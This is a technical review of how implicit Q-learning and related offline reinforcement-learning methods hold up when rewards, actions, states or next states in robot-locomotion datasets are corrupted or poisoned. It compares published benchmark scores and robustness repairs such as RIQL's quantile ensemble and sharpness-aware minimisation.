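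The algebra of IQL suggests a limit to how well it can tolerate corrupted rewards. If every reward is zero, Q = V = 0 solves both value losses exactly, every record gets the same weight, and the policy is plain behaviour cloning (BC). Any improvement over BC would then have to come from errors in the networks.

I don't think the survival instinct explains much of IQL's result in the main tests by Yang and colleagues. Those tests used medium-replay data, where Li and colleagues found that the instinct helped least. The Hopper and Walker2d medium-replay data contain many kinds of behaviour, so a policy can stay within the data and perform well or badly, and algorithms trained on wrong rewards generally did worse than those trained on the true one. In HalfCheetah every run lasts 1,000 steps, so length carries no information about performance, and algorithms trained on wrong rewards at best matched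 BC in most cases.

The sign-flip results support the same conclusion. If the data alone had raised IQL's score to 65 or 70 on Walker2d and Hopper, the score should have stayed there at ε = 2, where the average reward was close to zero. Instead, it fell nearly to BC's level, so the intact 70% of the rewards must have contributed most of IQL's advantage over BC.

The objection is stronger for better datasets. On the medium-expert data for Walker2d, IQL scores 110.7 with random rewards, but BC scores 97.9 without using rewards, so a high score there is weak evidence that an algorithm can cope with corrupted rewards. Li and colleagues recommend training on wrong rewards as a routine control, to show how much of a score comes from maximising return and how much from the data.

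### Poisoning with a target

Random flips alter the rewards of good and bad actions alike, so they shrink the difference between those rewards without reversing it. An attacker who can choose which rewards to alter can do far more damage with the same amount of alteration.

Suppose two equally common actions lead to the same next state and earn rewards of 2 and 3. Flipping the signs of 30% of the rewards changes the averages to 0.8 and 1.2, so the better action still leads by 0.4. The average absolute change is 1.5 per record. With the same average change, an attacker could lower every reward of 3 to 1.5 and raise every reward of 2 to 3.5, which would put the worse action ahead by 2. A third of that change would make the two actions equal (own arithmetic). The squared loss would accurately recover the corrupted averages, and with β = 3, IQL's policy would then copy the worse action almost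 exclusively.

*Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gumaste and Singh, 2024) presents an attack in which the attacker can change only rewards, cannot observe the training and does not know which algorithm the victim will use. The attack limits both the largest change to any single reward and the sum of all changes. It looks for high-performing and low-performing policies that the dataset covers, and alters the rewards so that the good policies appear bad and the bad ones good.

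The attacker does not need to know the algorithm, because Xu and colleagues assume that any efficient offline algorithm will find nearly the best policy among those the data support, an assumption close to the survival instinct. The attacker can therefore predict that the victim will learn whichever supported policy looks best under the altered rewards. The attack succeeds if a bad policy looks better than every good one by more than the algorithm's margin of error. Xu and colleagues regard the main difficulty of poisoning offline learners as the attacker's inability to remove good actions from the dataset, whereas it could mislead an online agent into not collecting them.

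Xu and colleagues tested their attack on D4RL datasets with IQL, CQL and a third algorithm that combines value learning with behaviour cloning. They report that it was effective in most cases on a limited budget and much more efficient than random attacks. They treat the random sign flip as a weak instance of their framework, and argue that tests against random strategies may not be enough to judge whether an algorithm is robust. I find this persuasive for IQL. Its policy step confines it to recorded behaviour, but medium-replay data include an agent's poor early attempts from training, and reversed advantages would direct the policy towards those.

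A more recent attack, described in *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Qiu, Zhao and Li, 2025), decides how much to change each record from the size of its training error, the difference between the record's target and its current Q-value. Under a squared loss, a record's effect on the network's update is proportional to this error. Qiu, Zhao and Li limit the sum of the squared changes over the whole dataset and show that the damage, as they measure it, is greatest when each change is proportional to the record's error. The attack therefore makes large changes to records that already fit badly and almost none to the rest.

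On Walker2d, the attack reduced IQL's return by 14.2% to 32.7% across seven settings and CQL's by 27.6% to 81.7%. Two other algorithms lost up to 82.5% and 85.1%. By these percentages IQL looks much the most robust, but its return on clean data was 1,779, less than half of CQL's 3,718, so it had less return to lose. Under attack, IQL's return was higher than CQL's in the four settings where CQL lost the most and lower in the other three (own comparison of the published returns).

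Choosing records by their error also worked less consistently against IQL. Qiu and colleagues describe altering high-error records, with a fixed limit per record, as clearly more damaging than altering random records in the same way, but for IQL the random attack did more damage in three of the seven settings. They derive their attack from the Q-learning target, which takes a maximum over actions, while IQL's target uses V, so the errors that guide the attack are not quite the ones that drive IQL's training.

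The attack also alters whole records, including states, and Qiu and colleagues report no run with only the rewards changed, so their figures do not show how much of IQL's loss came from the corrupted rewards.

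## Corrupted actions

A corrupted action leaves the target for Q correct but attaches it to the wrong input, whereas a corrupted reward changes the target itself. Suppose the robot took action a in state s, received r and reached s', but the dataset lists the action as â. The record (s, â, r, s') then pairs â with the consequences of a.

When a corrupted record lists an action â in place of the action a that was taken, IQL trains both Q and the policy on it. The loss for Q moves Q(s, â) towards r + γV(s'), which estimates the value of a, so Q learns a's value for â. The policy loss then trains the policy to output â, with a weight that depends on Q(s, â). The damage to Q is mild if â is close to a, since similar actions usually have similar values. The damage to the policy depends mainly on whether the errors in the recorded actions point in the same direction or in different ones.

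### Noise that cancels and a shift that does not

IQL's deterministic policy outputs a weighted average of the recorded actions, so it averages the errors in those actions with the same weights. If the errors have zero mean and are independent of the weights, they cancel out as the number of records grows.

In the two-action state from earlier, the actions −1 and +1 have values of 0 and 1, and the policy outputs 0.905 on clean data. The random rule at ε = 1 moves 30% of the labels by up to one standard deviation, which is 1 here. The altered copies of +1 are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and those of −1 between −2 and 0. The two groups do not overlap, so Q can still assign them different values, and the weights and the output of 0.905 stay the same. With only 100 records, the output would typically shift by about 0.04 by chance (own arithmetic).

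The cancellation is less exact for larger noise, because IQL computes a record's weight from Q(s, â), which depends on where the noise put the label. At ε = 2, half of the altered copies of +1 land above 1, where every record has a high value. The other half land between −1 and 1, where they mix with altered copies of −1 and Q learns an average of 0.5. The records above 1 get more weight, so the output rises to 0.99 (own arithmetic), which is still a small error for so much noise.

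The adversarial rule moves each chosen label towards a lower value of Q_p, the function that Yang and colleagues trained on clean data. Q_p changes smoothly, so the labels of similar records tend to move in the same direction. Suppose the rule lowers 30% of the labels in the example by 1. Some +1 labels become 0 and some −1 labels become −2. Q learns that the action 0 is worth 1, because the outcomes recorded with it came from +1, so the altered records keep their full weight. The policy's output falls by 0.3, to 0.605 (own arithmetic). Adding more records corrupted in the same way would not reverse this shift.

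### What happens to imitation alone

Behaviour cloning (BC) isolates the effect of corrupted actions on the policy, because it learns no value function. When Yang and colleagues added random noise to the actions, BC scored 36.2 on HalfCheetah, 18.1 on Walker2d and 22.8 on Hopper. These scores are no worse than the 35.8, 16.0 and 19.5 it got with false rewards, which it ignores. Under the adversarial rule, it scored 14.0, 5.4 and 15.5.

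Random labels can also produce a shift if they are not centred on the true action. In *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022) replaced up to 20% of the actions in recordings of expert agents on four simulated robots. They either set the false actions to the limits of the allowed range, −1 or +1, or drew them uniformly from the whole range. Plain behaviour cloning failed badly, and with 15% of the actions set to the limits, it did not reach expert level at any dataset size between 5,000 and 80,000 state-action pairs.

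Both kinds of replacement action average zero, whatever the expert did. If the expert's action is 0.9 and 20% of the labels are replaced, the labels average 0.72 (own arithmetic). The policy therefore learns to act too weakly, and more data only brings its estimate closer to 0.72.

Liu and colleagues fixed this by changing how the loss combines records. Their method splits the data at random into small batches, computes on each batch how much worse the current policy fits than a rival policy, and updates both policies using only the batch with the median result. The batches are small enough that at most a third can contain a false action, so false actions cannot shift the median far, although they could shift a mean by any amount. The method scored nearly as well as cloning the uncorrupted expert data.

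This repair depends on most recorded actions coming from one good expert. In medium-replay data, the best action for a state may be rare, and a median over batches could discard it along with the errors. IQL's weights have a different weakness: they favour records with good outcomes, and a record with a false label can have a good outcome. Liu and colleagues raise a related objection to an earlier method that weights each record by its likelihood under the previous policy. If false records start with large weights, reweighting increases their influence.

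However, imitating recorded actions does not always make an algorithm tolerant of noise. Decision Transformer, the sequence model mentioned earlier, also learns to predict recorded actions. It scored 65.5 on Walker2d and 78.0 on Hopper when Yang and colleagues randomly altered the rewards, but only 10.3 and 15.5 when they randomly altered the actions, possibly because it also takes earlier actions as input. Averaging removes zero-mean errors from the outputs a model is trained to match, but does not generally remove the effect of errors in its inputs.

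### Methods that evaluate unseen actions

The table gives the scores that Yang and colleagues report for corrupted actions at a rate of 30% and ε = 1, in the order HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Hopper. I calculated the averages.

| Method | Random | Average | Adversarial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDAC | 47.4, 83.2, 100.8 | 77.1 | 32.7, 41.9, 25.7 | 33.4 |
| RIQL | 42.9, 84.6, 90.6 | 72.7 | 31.7, 66.1, 63.6 | 53.8 |
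| SQL | 42.9, 76.0, 73.4 | 64.1 | 32.7, 31.3, 30.0 | 31.3 |
| IQL | 42.2, 71.3, 76.3 | 63.3 | 27.5, 27.5, 37.9 | 31.0 |
| CQL | 19.9, 62.7, 69.8 | 50.8 | −2.3, 27.0, 32.2 | 19.0 |
| MSG | 52.0, 25.3, 37.6 | 38.3 | 37.3, 5.4, 23.0 | 21.9 |
| BC | 36.2, 18.1, 22.8 | 25.7 | 14.0, 5.4, 15.5 | 11.6 |

Random noise has little effect on IQL's scores for two of the robots. *Drift Q-Learning* lists clean-data scores for IQL of 45, 73 and 95 on the same three datasets. Those scores come from other runs, so small differences mean little, but on Hopper IQL scores about 19 points lower with noise. The Hopper score with noise is uncertain, at 76.3 ± 15.4.

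EDAC beats IQL on all three robots under random noise, even though EDAC evaluates unseen actions throughout training. This counts against the most natural explanation of IQL's tolerance, which is that IQL never relies on the value of an action outside the dataset. If that were the main protection against bad actions, EDAC should do worse than IQL here, as it does when the rewards are corrupted.

The difference comes from how each algorithm trains its policy. EDAC's policy moves towards actions with high estimated values and is not trained to copy the recorded ones, so a false action label can mislead it only through Q. The reward and next state are still true, so the label does not corrupt Q's target, and moderate noise only blurs Q between neighbouring actions. IQL's Q has the same blur, and its policy also copies the false label. Based on an ablation, Yang and colleagues attribute most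 of IQL's robustness to its weighted imitation, but when the recorded actions are false, this imitation brings the corruption directly into the policy.

IQL's restriction to recorded actions also does not protect it from the false label itself. â may be an action that nobody took in the state where it appears, but IQL treats it as recorded, trains Q on it with a false outcome, and imitates it.

EDAC does not beat IQL on every test. When Yang and colleagues doubled the random noise to ε = 2, EDAC still beat IQL on Walker2d (77.5 against 69.9) but fell to 31.9 on Hopper, where IQL scored 75.1. On medium-expert data, which mix expert and medium-quality runs, EDAC scored 45.4, 48.4 and 23.5, against 88.6, 112.7 and 77.8 for IQL. Blurred values may do more harm when the data cover a narrow range of actions, because a policy that follows Q soon leaves that range. Yang and colleagues do not test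 this.

CQL also evaluates unseen actions, and on the medium-expert data it scored 109.2 on Walker2d and 83.5 on Hopper, about level with IQL. On HalfCheetah it was well behind, at 67.5. So whether a method evaluates unseen actions does not predict how well it handles corrupted ones. Both kinds of method have a correct target. In line with this, Yang and colleagues found that the Huber loss helps RIQL less with corrupted actions than with corrupted rewards.

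The Ant Maze results favour IQL, but they are weak evidence on this question. IQL scored 33.1 to 65.6 with corrupted actions, close to the 30 to 74 that *Drift Q-Learning* reports for it on clean data, so the noise seems to have done little harm. EDAC scored 0 on all four mazes, but it also scored 0 there under every other kind of corruption, so it may simply be unable to learn these tasks.

### When the shift gets larger

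On Walker2d and Hopper, IQL scores less than half as much under the adversarial rule as under random noise of the same scale. RIQL recovers much of this loss at ε = 1, partly because its quantile Q-ensemble gives less weight to records on which several Q-functions disagree. But both methods fail at ε = 2, as the next table shows for the two robots Yang and colleagues tested at that scale.

| Corruption of 30% of actions | IQL, Walker2d | IQL, Hopper | RIQL, Walker2d | RIQL, Hopper |
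|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, ε = 1 | 71.3 | 76.3 | 84.6 | 90.6 |
| Random, ε = 2 | 69.9 | 75.1 | 82.9 | 92.7 |
| Adversarial, ε = 1 | 27.5 | 37.9 | 66.1 | 63.6 |
| Adversarial, ε = 2 | 3.0 | 21.8 | 7.9 | 23.8 |

Doubling the random noise makes almost no difference to either method, so the size of the errors cannot be what makes them fail. If a state's recorded actions form a single cluster with equal weights, moving 30% of them in one direction shifts their average by up to 0.3 standard deviations at ε = 1 and 0.6 at ε = 2 (own arithmetic). A walking robot whose torque is off by that much at every step is likely to fall.

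RIQL still trains its policy by weighted squared distance to the recorded actions, so only the weights can keep it from copying false ones. The weights help only if the Q-functions disagree about the false records. A large shift in a common direction could make a group of false records consistent with one another, and the Q-functions would then agree about them. This is a guess, since Yang and colleagues publish no measurements of the weights in this setting. No other method they tested does much better at ε = 2. The best scores are EDAC's 9.2 on Walker2d and RIQL's 23.8 on Hopper.

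### Poor actions that were really taken

A dataset can also contain bad actions that were recorded correctly. If the robot really took a clumsy action, the reward and next state show what that action led to, so Q can learn that it was worth little, and IQL then gives the record a small weight. This fails for a mislabelled action because the recorded reward and next state came from a different action.

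In the two-action state, suppose that the shifted labels were true, so that the robot really took the actions 0 and −2 in 30% of the records. Suppose also that an action's value increases linearly, from 0 at −1 to 1 at +1 and at the same rate outside that range. Q then learns that the action 0 is worth 0.5 instead of 1, and that −2 is worth −0.5 instead of 0. The policy outputs 0.82, compared with 0.605 when the same labels were false and 0.905 on the original data (own arithmetic). The two corrupted datasets contain identical states and actions, so only a method that uses the outcomes can distinguish them, and behaviour cloning would output −0.3 for both.

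The corruption test in *Drift Q-Learning* appears to be of this milder kind. It introduces 20% to 40% random actions during data collection, whereas Liu and colleagues changed the labels in finished recordings. The paper does not state that the simulator carried out the random actions, but that is the natural reading of a change to data collection.

The method it introduces, DriftQL, trains a policy that turns random noise into an action in one step. One part of its loss keeps the generated actions near the recorded ones, and another moves them towards higher Q. On a task where a robot arm moves a cube, DriftQL had the highest success rate at every level of random actions. On a large Ant Maze task, ReBRAC, which also trains its policy towards both goals, did better at the lower levels, and DriftQL led at 40%. Both methods evaluate actions that their own policies propose, so here too methods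 that evaluate unseen actions got good results despite poor behaviour in the data.

The paper's discussion of this test names only DriftQL and ReBRAC, so it gives no evidence on whether IQL tolerates random actions. On clean data, IQL succeeded 85% of the time on the cube task and 48% on the maze task, compared with 93% and 95% for DriftQL. Because IQL would have started the maze test far behind, a fair comparison would measure how far each method drops from its own clean score. A direct test of the distinction would train IQL twice with the same random actions, once on data where the simulator carried them out and once on data where they were only written into the record.

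## Corrupted observations

A corrupted observation leaves a record's action, reward and next state intact. Suppose the robot was in state s, took action a, received r and reached s', but the dataset lists the state as ŝ. All three of IQL's losses then use the right action and outcome with the wrong state. The loss for Q moves Q(ŝ, a) towards r + γV(s'), which is a fair estimate of the value of a in s. The loss for V moves V(ŝ) towards that estimate, and the policy loss trains the policy to output a in ŝ.

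The robot was never in ŝ and may be unable to reach it. The trained agent observes only true states, so the false record can harm it only because training a network on ŝ also changes the network's output at nearby true states.

### Errors in the input do not average out

Random errors in recorded actions largely cancel out, but those in recorded states weaken the relation between state and action, an effect statisticians call regression dilution.

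Suppose a one-dimensional state s has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the right action is always −s, which pushes the state back towards the middle. The random rule at ε = 1 adds noise between −1 and 1 to 30% of the recorded states, which raises the variance across all records from 1 to 1.1. The best straight-line fit to the records is then −0.91s, so the policy pushes back 9% too weakly, however many records it has (own arithmetic).

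The loss can be much larger when several dimensions move together, as a walking robot's joints do. Suppose two joint angles each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.91. The difference between them has a variance of only 0.18. The rule scales its noise to each angle's standard deviation and ignores the correlation, so it adds 0.2 to that variance. If the right action depends on the difference, the fitted response falls to 47% of its proper strength (own arithmetic). These figures assume a linear fit, and a neural network can also fit curves, so they are a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

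### Which part of IQL suffers

The table gives the scores Yang and colleagues report for corrupted observations on the medium-replay data, with a corruption rate of 30% and ε = 1. The scores are in the order HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Hopper. I calculated the averages.

| Method | Random | Average | Adversarial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIQL | 27.3, 28.4, 62.4 | 39.4 | 35.7, 70.0, 50.8 | 52.2 |
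| IQL | 21.4, 27.2, 52.0 | 33.5 | 32.6, 37.7, 32.8 | 34.4 |
| CQL | 9.0, 19.4, 42.8 | 23.7 | 5.0, 61.8, 78.0 | 48.3 |
| BC | 33.4, 9.6, 21.5 | 21.5 | 34.5, 12.7, 21.6 | 22.9 |
| SQL | 4.1, 0.6, 5.2 | 3.3 | 8.3, 1.8, 8.2 | 6.1 |
| MSG | −0.2, −0.4, 6.9 | 2.1 | 1.1, 2.9, 16.0 | 6.7 |
| EDAC | 2.1, −0.2, 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1, 0.0, 36.2 | 12.4 |

EDAC, which did best with randomly altered actions, averages 1.0 with randomly altered states. SQL, which trains Q only on recorded actions and imitates the better ones, also collapses, so those two features are not enough to protect a method from altered states.

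BC helps show where the damage occurs because it has only a policy loss. It scores 35.8, 16.0 and 19.5 with true states, so random errors in the states barely change its scores on HalfCheetah and Hopper, and the drop on Walker2d is within the spread between seeds. Results are similar on the medium-expert data, where BC scores 51.6, 106.2 and 52.7 with false states and 59.9, 97.9 and 52.4 with true ones.

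IQL's policy loss is BC's loss with a weight on each record. Yet IQL scores 12 points below BC on HalfCheetah. On the medium-expert data it also scores well below BC, with 71.1 ± 23.5 on Walker2d and 23.2 ± 33.6 on Hopper. The spreads are wide, but the comparison suggests that the weights, which come from Q and V, cause the lower scores.

One likely reason is that the dataset has few or no true observations near ŝ to constrain the value estimates there. Q and V are separate networks, so their errors there can differ. With β = 3, overestimating the advantage by 1 multiplies a record's weight by about 20, and the cap allows weights of up to 100 (own arithmetic). A few false records could then account for much of the policy's training. Yang and colleagues publish no measurements of the weights, so this remains a guess.

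### Larger errors are not always worse

Doubling the scale of the corruption had a surprising effect on the two robots that Yang and colleagues tested at both scales.

| Corruption of 30% of states | IQL, Walker2d | IQL, Hopper | RIQL, Walker2d | RIQL, Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, ε = 1 | 27.2 | 52.0 | 28.4 | 62.4 |
| Random, ε = 2 | 27.4 | 69.7 | 50.3 | 55.8 |
| Adversarial, ε = 1 | 37.7 | 32.8 | 70.0 | 50.8 |
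| Adversarial, ε = 2 | 47.0 | 44.3 | 71.5 | 57.0 |

IQL scored at least as high at the larger scale in all four comparisons, and with random noise on Hopper it beat RIQL (69.7 ± 7.0 against 55.8 ± 17.4). The straight-line example predicts a drop, with its response falling from 0.91 to 0.71 of the proper strength at ε = 2 (own arithmetic). A flexible network may avoid this drop because larger errors put ŝ further from any true state, where the network can fit the false record with little change to its output at the states the robot visits.

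The pattern is different on HalfCheetah. Xu and Chen ran IQL there with random noise, and it scored 35.9, 31.8, 21.0 and 17.6 at ε = 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2. Larger errors still did more harm, but raising ε from 1 to 2 lowered the score by only 3.4 points.

The adversarial rule does not reliably do more damage than random noise. It hurts IQL less than random noise does on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, but more on Hopper. CQL's average score is twice as high under the adversarial rule as under random noise. The rule searches for states with a low value under EDAC's Q_p, and that value has no direct connection to what IQL or CQL will do with the altered record.

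Much smaller errors made IQL fail in the mazes. Yang and colleagues had found the algorithms more sensitive to this kind of noise in Ant Maze, so they limited the changes there to 0.3 standard deviations, applied to 20% of the states. IQL scored 7.4 and 11.9 on the two medium mazes and 0 on the two large ones. The state includes the robot's position, and a small shift in position can put a record on the wrong side of a wall.

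### Observation normalisation

RIQL's first change to IQL puts every dimension of the state on the same scale. For each dimension, it computes a mean and a variance over all N records, using both the states and the next states:

μ = (1/2N) Σ (s_i + s'_i)

σ² = (1/2N) Σ [(s_i − μ)² + (s'_i − μ)²]

It then replaces s with (s − μ)/σ and s' with (s' − μ)/σ. Yang and colleagues pool s and s' to compute μ and σ because either one can be corrupted independently. Using a single μ and σ also gives a true state the same normalised value whether it appears as s or as s'.

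The mean and standard deviation used for normalisation come from the corrupted dataset, which is unavoidable if nobody knows which records are false. This matters little at the usual settings, where random noise at ε = 1 in 30% of the states raises σ by about 2.5% (own arithmetic). The agent must also apply the same transformation when it acts. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* describes this step, normalising the states from the environment with the mean and standard deviation of the corrupted data.

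Fujimoto and Gu had found that normalising states brings no significant improvement on clean data. Yang and colleagues compared IQL with and without normalisation on medium-replay and medium-expert data under several kinds of corruption, and the normalised version did better in most settings. When they removed normalisation from RIQL, its average score on Walker2d and Hopper fell under all four kinds of corruption.

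Their only explanation is that normalisation probably keeps features with large values from having undue influence. A robot's state mixes quantities of very different sizes. If a height varies by 0.1 and a joint velocity by 5, the random rule shifts the second input by up to 50 times as much as the first (own arithmetic). Without normalisation, the network receives this difference at full size.

However, dividing by σ shrinks the noise and the useful variation in a dimension by the same factor, so it cannot make a false state easier to recognise. It probably helps by making training easier, which would fit the finding that it helps with false rewards and actions as well as false states. No one has yet explained why the benefit is larger on corrupted data than on clean data.

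### The quantile Q-ensemble

RIQL's second change extends clipped double Q-learning from two Q-functions to three or five. It also replaces the minimum of their estimates with a low quantile, partly because the minimum can keep lowering the estimates when next states are corrupted.

To find the α-quantile for a record, RIQL sorts the K values from lowest to highest and computes a position in the list,

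p = α(K − 1) + 1.

If p is a whole number, the quantile is the value at that position. Otherwise, with i the whole part of p, it interpolates between the neighbours:

Q_α = Q_(i) + (p − i) · (Q_(i+1) − Q_(i)),

where Q_(i) is the i-th lowest value. Suppose five Q-functions give 10, 12, 13, 14 and 16 for the same state and action. Their mean is 13.

| α | Position p | Q_α | Penalty (mean − Q_α) |
|---|---|---|---|
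| 0 | 1 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 10.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 12 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 13 | 0 |

For K = 2, the formula reduces to (1 − α) times the smaller value plus α times the larger. Setting α = 0 leaves only the smaller value, which gives IQL's clipped double Q-learning.

A low quantile works as a lower confidence bound, which is an estimate minus some multiple of its uncertainty. If the K values follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ_Q, then the expected quantile is approximately

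m − Φ⁻¹( [(1 − α)(K − 1) + 0.625] / (K + 0.25) ) · σ_Q,

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations. The approximation applies when p is a whole number. For K = 5 it gives m − 1.18σ_Q at α = 0, m − 0.50σ_Q at α = 0.25, and m at α = 0.5. For IQL's pair of functions it gives m − 0.59σ_Q (own arithmetic). More functions or a smaller α therefore mean a heavier penalty for the same disagreement.

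A heavier penalty is not the full explanation, though. Against random observation corruption, Yang and colleagues used α = 0.1 with K = 5 on HalfCheetah, α = 0.25 with K = 5 on Walker2d and α = 0.25 with K = 3 on Hopper. By the same formula, with interpolation, these settings subtract about 0.91, 0.50 and 0.43 standard deviations. Only the HalfCheetah penalty is heavier than IQL's 0.59.

On the other two robots, the ensemble must help for another reason, possibly because its estimates vary less. If the Q-functions' errors were independent and normal, the smaller of two values would have a standard deviation of 0.83σ_Q, and the second-lowest of five only 0.56σ_Q (own arithmetic). When Yang and colleagues put the minimum of two back into RIQL, the average score for Walker2d and Hopper fell more under observation and action corruption than under reward or next-state corruption.

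### How disagreement lowers a record's weight

The ensemble can protect the policy only if the Q-functions disagree more about corrupted records than about clean ones. Many consistent records around a point keep the values from all K networks similar there. A corrupted record often stands alone or conflicts with its neighbours, so the networks fit it differently. Yang and colleagues measured the penalty, the ensemble mean minus Q_α, on the clean and corrupted parts of a dataset and found it larger on the corrupted part.

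Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), a different group, provide further support in *Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions*. Their method, TRACER, learns a distribution of values for each record and measures its entropy, which is high when the distribution is spread out. They corrupted all four elements of the data at once and drew 500 batches at regular points in training, each with 32 clean and 32 corrupted records. The corrupted half tended to have higher entropy, and the share of batches showing this pattern rose unevenly during training. TRACER therefore gives high-entropy records less influence on the value functions.

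RIQL trains V on Q_α, so uncertain records lower V. It also computes the advantage as Q_α − V, so uncertain records get a smaller weight in the policy loss. Suppose a clean record in the same state as the uncertain record in the table has Q-values of 12.8, 12.9, 13.0, 13.1 and 13.2. Both records have a mean of 13, so an algorithm that used the mean would give them equal weight. At α = 0.25, Q_α is 12.9 for the clean record and 12 for the uncertain one. With β = 3, the uncertain record's weight is exp(−2.7), or about 1/15, of the clean one's. At α = 0.1, it would be about 1/450 (own arithmetic).

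EDAC and MSG aim such a penalty at unseen actions, while RIQL applies it to records in the dataset, since those may be false.

This repair works better for a false action than for a false state. When only the action is false, the state is real, so V(s) also depends on clean records nearby. The penalty lowers Q_α more than V(s), and the advantage drops. When the state is false, V(ŝ) is learned mostly from the corrupted record itself. The V-loss moves V(ŝ) towards the penalised Q_α, and if ŝ has no neighbours, the two fall together. The advantage then returns to about zero and the record keeps a weight of about 1, however much the Q-functions disagree. The penalty lowers the record's weight only if V(ŝ) still reflects the true states around ŝ. These effects follow from the losses, but no published test measures them.

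### Where RIQL gains least

Under random corruption, RIQL improves on IQL by an average of 5.8 points when the states are corrupted, compared with 9.4 for actions, 11.4 for rewards and 39.0 for next states (own calculation from the published scores). With corrupted states, the gain on Walker2d is 1.2 points, well within the spread between seeds. BC beats RIQL on HalfCheetah, 33.4 to 27.3, and Decision Transformer beats it on Walker2d, 54.5 to 28.4. Yang and colleagues attribute Decision Transformer's result to its use of past states as well as the current one. Under adversarial corruption, RIQL gains 17.8 points over IQL with corrupted states and only 7.2 with corrupted rewards.

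Yang and colleagues also varied the share of randomly corrupted records on Walker2d from 0 to 50%, and RIQL again did worst when the states were corrupted. They attribute this to an additional distribution shift, in which the states in the training data no longer match those the agent encounters when it acts. They do not test this explanation separately, but it is plausible because a corrupted state changes the input to every network, while RIQL's Huber loss limits only the effect of extreme targets.

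Even the 5.8-point gain is uncertain. Two groups later reran both algorithms on the same three datasets, with random observation corruption at the same rate and scale.

| Scores for random corruption | IQL | Average | RIQL | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 21.4, 27.2, 52.0 | 33.5 | 27.3, 28.4, 62.4 | 39.4 |
| Xu and Chen | 21.0, 24.7, 58.4 | 34.7 | 26.0, 30.5, 44.1 | 33.5 |
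| Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ADG* | 19.2, 47.6, 17.5 (HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d) | 28.1 | 19.9, 34.0, 14.2 (same order) | 22.7 |

IQL beats RIQL on Hopper in both reruns, by about 14 points each time. The ADG test is harder because it alters states in whole runs, so a false state also appears as the next state of the previous record. Xu and Chen altered only s and kept the settings of the published RIQL code. Yang and colleagues had chosen K, α and the Huber setting separately for each robot and kind of corruption, and a rerun with one common setting would lose that advantage. Xu and Chen do not say whether they used separate settings or a common one. In their adversarial test, RIQL kept a clear lead, averaging 43.2 against 31.1 for IQL.

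ADG repairs the data before any reinforcement learning. One diffusion model, a kind of network that learns to remove noise, uses a window of neighbouring steps to identify records that look corrupted. A second, trained on the remaining records, then rewrites the suspect ones. The repairs raised IQL's average from 28.1 to 43.0 and RIQL's from 22.7 to 44.5. These gains were larger than the differences between the two algorithms.

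### Sharpness-aware minimisation

In November 2025, Xu and Chen proposed changing how IQL's networks are trained without changing the losses. They hypothesise that corrupted data create sharp minima, settings of a network's weights at which the loss is low but rises steeply if the weights change a little. A network in a sharp minimum tends to generalise badly. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), an existing technique from supervised learning, steers training towards flat minima.

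Each update has two steps. The first computes the gradient of the loss L at the current weights θ and moves uphill by a fixed distance ρ,

θ' = θ + ρ · ∇L(θ) / ‖∇L(θ)‖,

which approximates the worst point within that distance. The second step computes the gradient at θ' and uses it to update the original θ. The network therefore learns to have a low loss over a whole neighbourhood of weights, at the price of two gradient computations per update.

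Xu and Chen tried SAM on RIQL's policy, Q and V networks, alone and in combination, using HalfCheetah with random observation corruption. Applying it to V alone raised the average score over four values of ρ from 26.0 to 29.0, while applying it to the policy or Q alone lowered the score to about 23. They therefore use SAM only for V, the network whose output is least constrained at a corrupted state.

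The next table shows their results for corrupted observations. Each figure is the mean of three seeds, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Corruption and robot | IQL | IQL + SAM | RIQL | RIQL + SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, HalfCheetah | 21.0 (3.0) | 33.3 (1.5) | 26.0 (3.6) | 33.7 (2.5) |
| Random, Walker2d | 24.7 (7.1) | 31.8 (8.9) | 30.5 (11.8) | 30.9 (9.6) |
| Random, Hopper | 58.4 (1.5) | 73.2 (11.7) | 44.1 (8.4) | 53.2 (2.0) |
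| Adversarial, HalfCheetah | 30.3 (4.3) | 32.4 (2.3) | 38.5 (0.7) | 35.9 (3.1) |
| Adversarial, Walker2d | 21.2 (12.6) | 31.9 (4.0) | 41.9 (8.4) | 50.1 (10.8) |
| Adversarial, Hopper | 41.9 (1.3) | 67.2 (10.4) | 49.1 (3.0) | 65.3 (15.1) |

SAM raised IQL's mean score in all six settings, by 12 points on average (own arithmetic). It also raised the mean in all six settings where Xu and Chen corrupted states, actions and rewards together, and it helped IQL on HalfCheetah at every corruption rate from 20% to 50%. RIQL with SAM scored lower than plain RIQL in one of the first six settings and in three of the six with mixed corruption, although Xu and Chen claim a consistent improvement for RIQL.

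Several gains are no larger than the spread between seeds, and three seeds give only a rough estimate of that spread. Xu and Chen chose ρ separately for each algorithm, robot and type of corruption, from 0.1 to 1.0, and don't describe a separate test for choosing it. If they used the reported scores to choose it, the gains are somewhat too high. The score for one setting, IQL with SAM on HalfCheetah, is 33.3 in the main results but 30.3 in the appendix.

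The explanation is less well supported than the gains. Xu and Chen show that the reward surface of one HalfCheetah agent, a plot of how reward changes with the agent's parameters, is smoother with SAM, but their hypothesis is about the loss of V, which they do not plot. The work is a short, early report, a student abstract accepted for oral presentation at AAAI 2026. Repeating the experiments with more seeds and one fixed value of ρ would show how much of IQL's gain remains.

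## Corrupted next states

A false next state enters IQL only through V(s') in the target for Q. Suppose the robot took action a in state s, received r and reached s', but the dataset lists the next state as ŝ'. The reward is still right, and the policy loss still trains the network to imitate a real action in a real state, but the target for Q becomes r + γV(ŝ') instead of r + γV(s').

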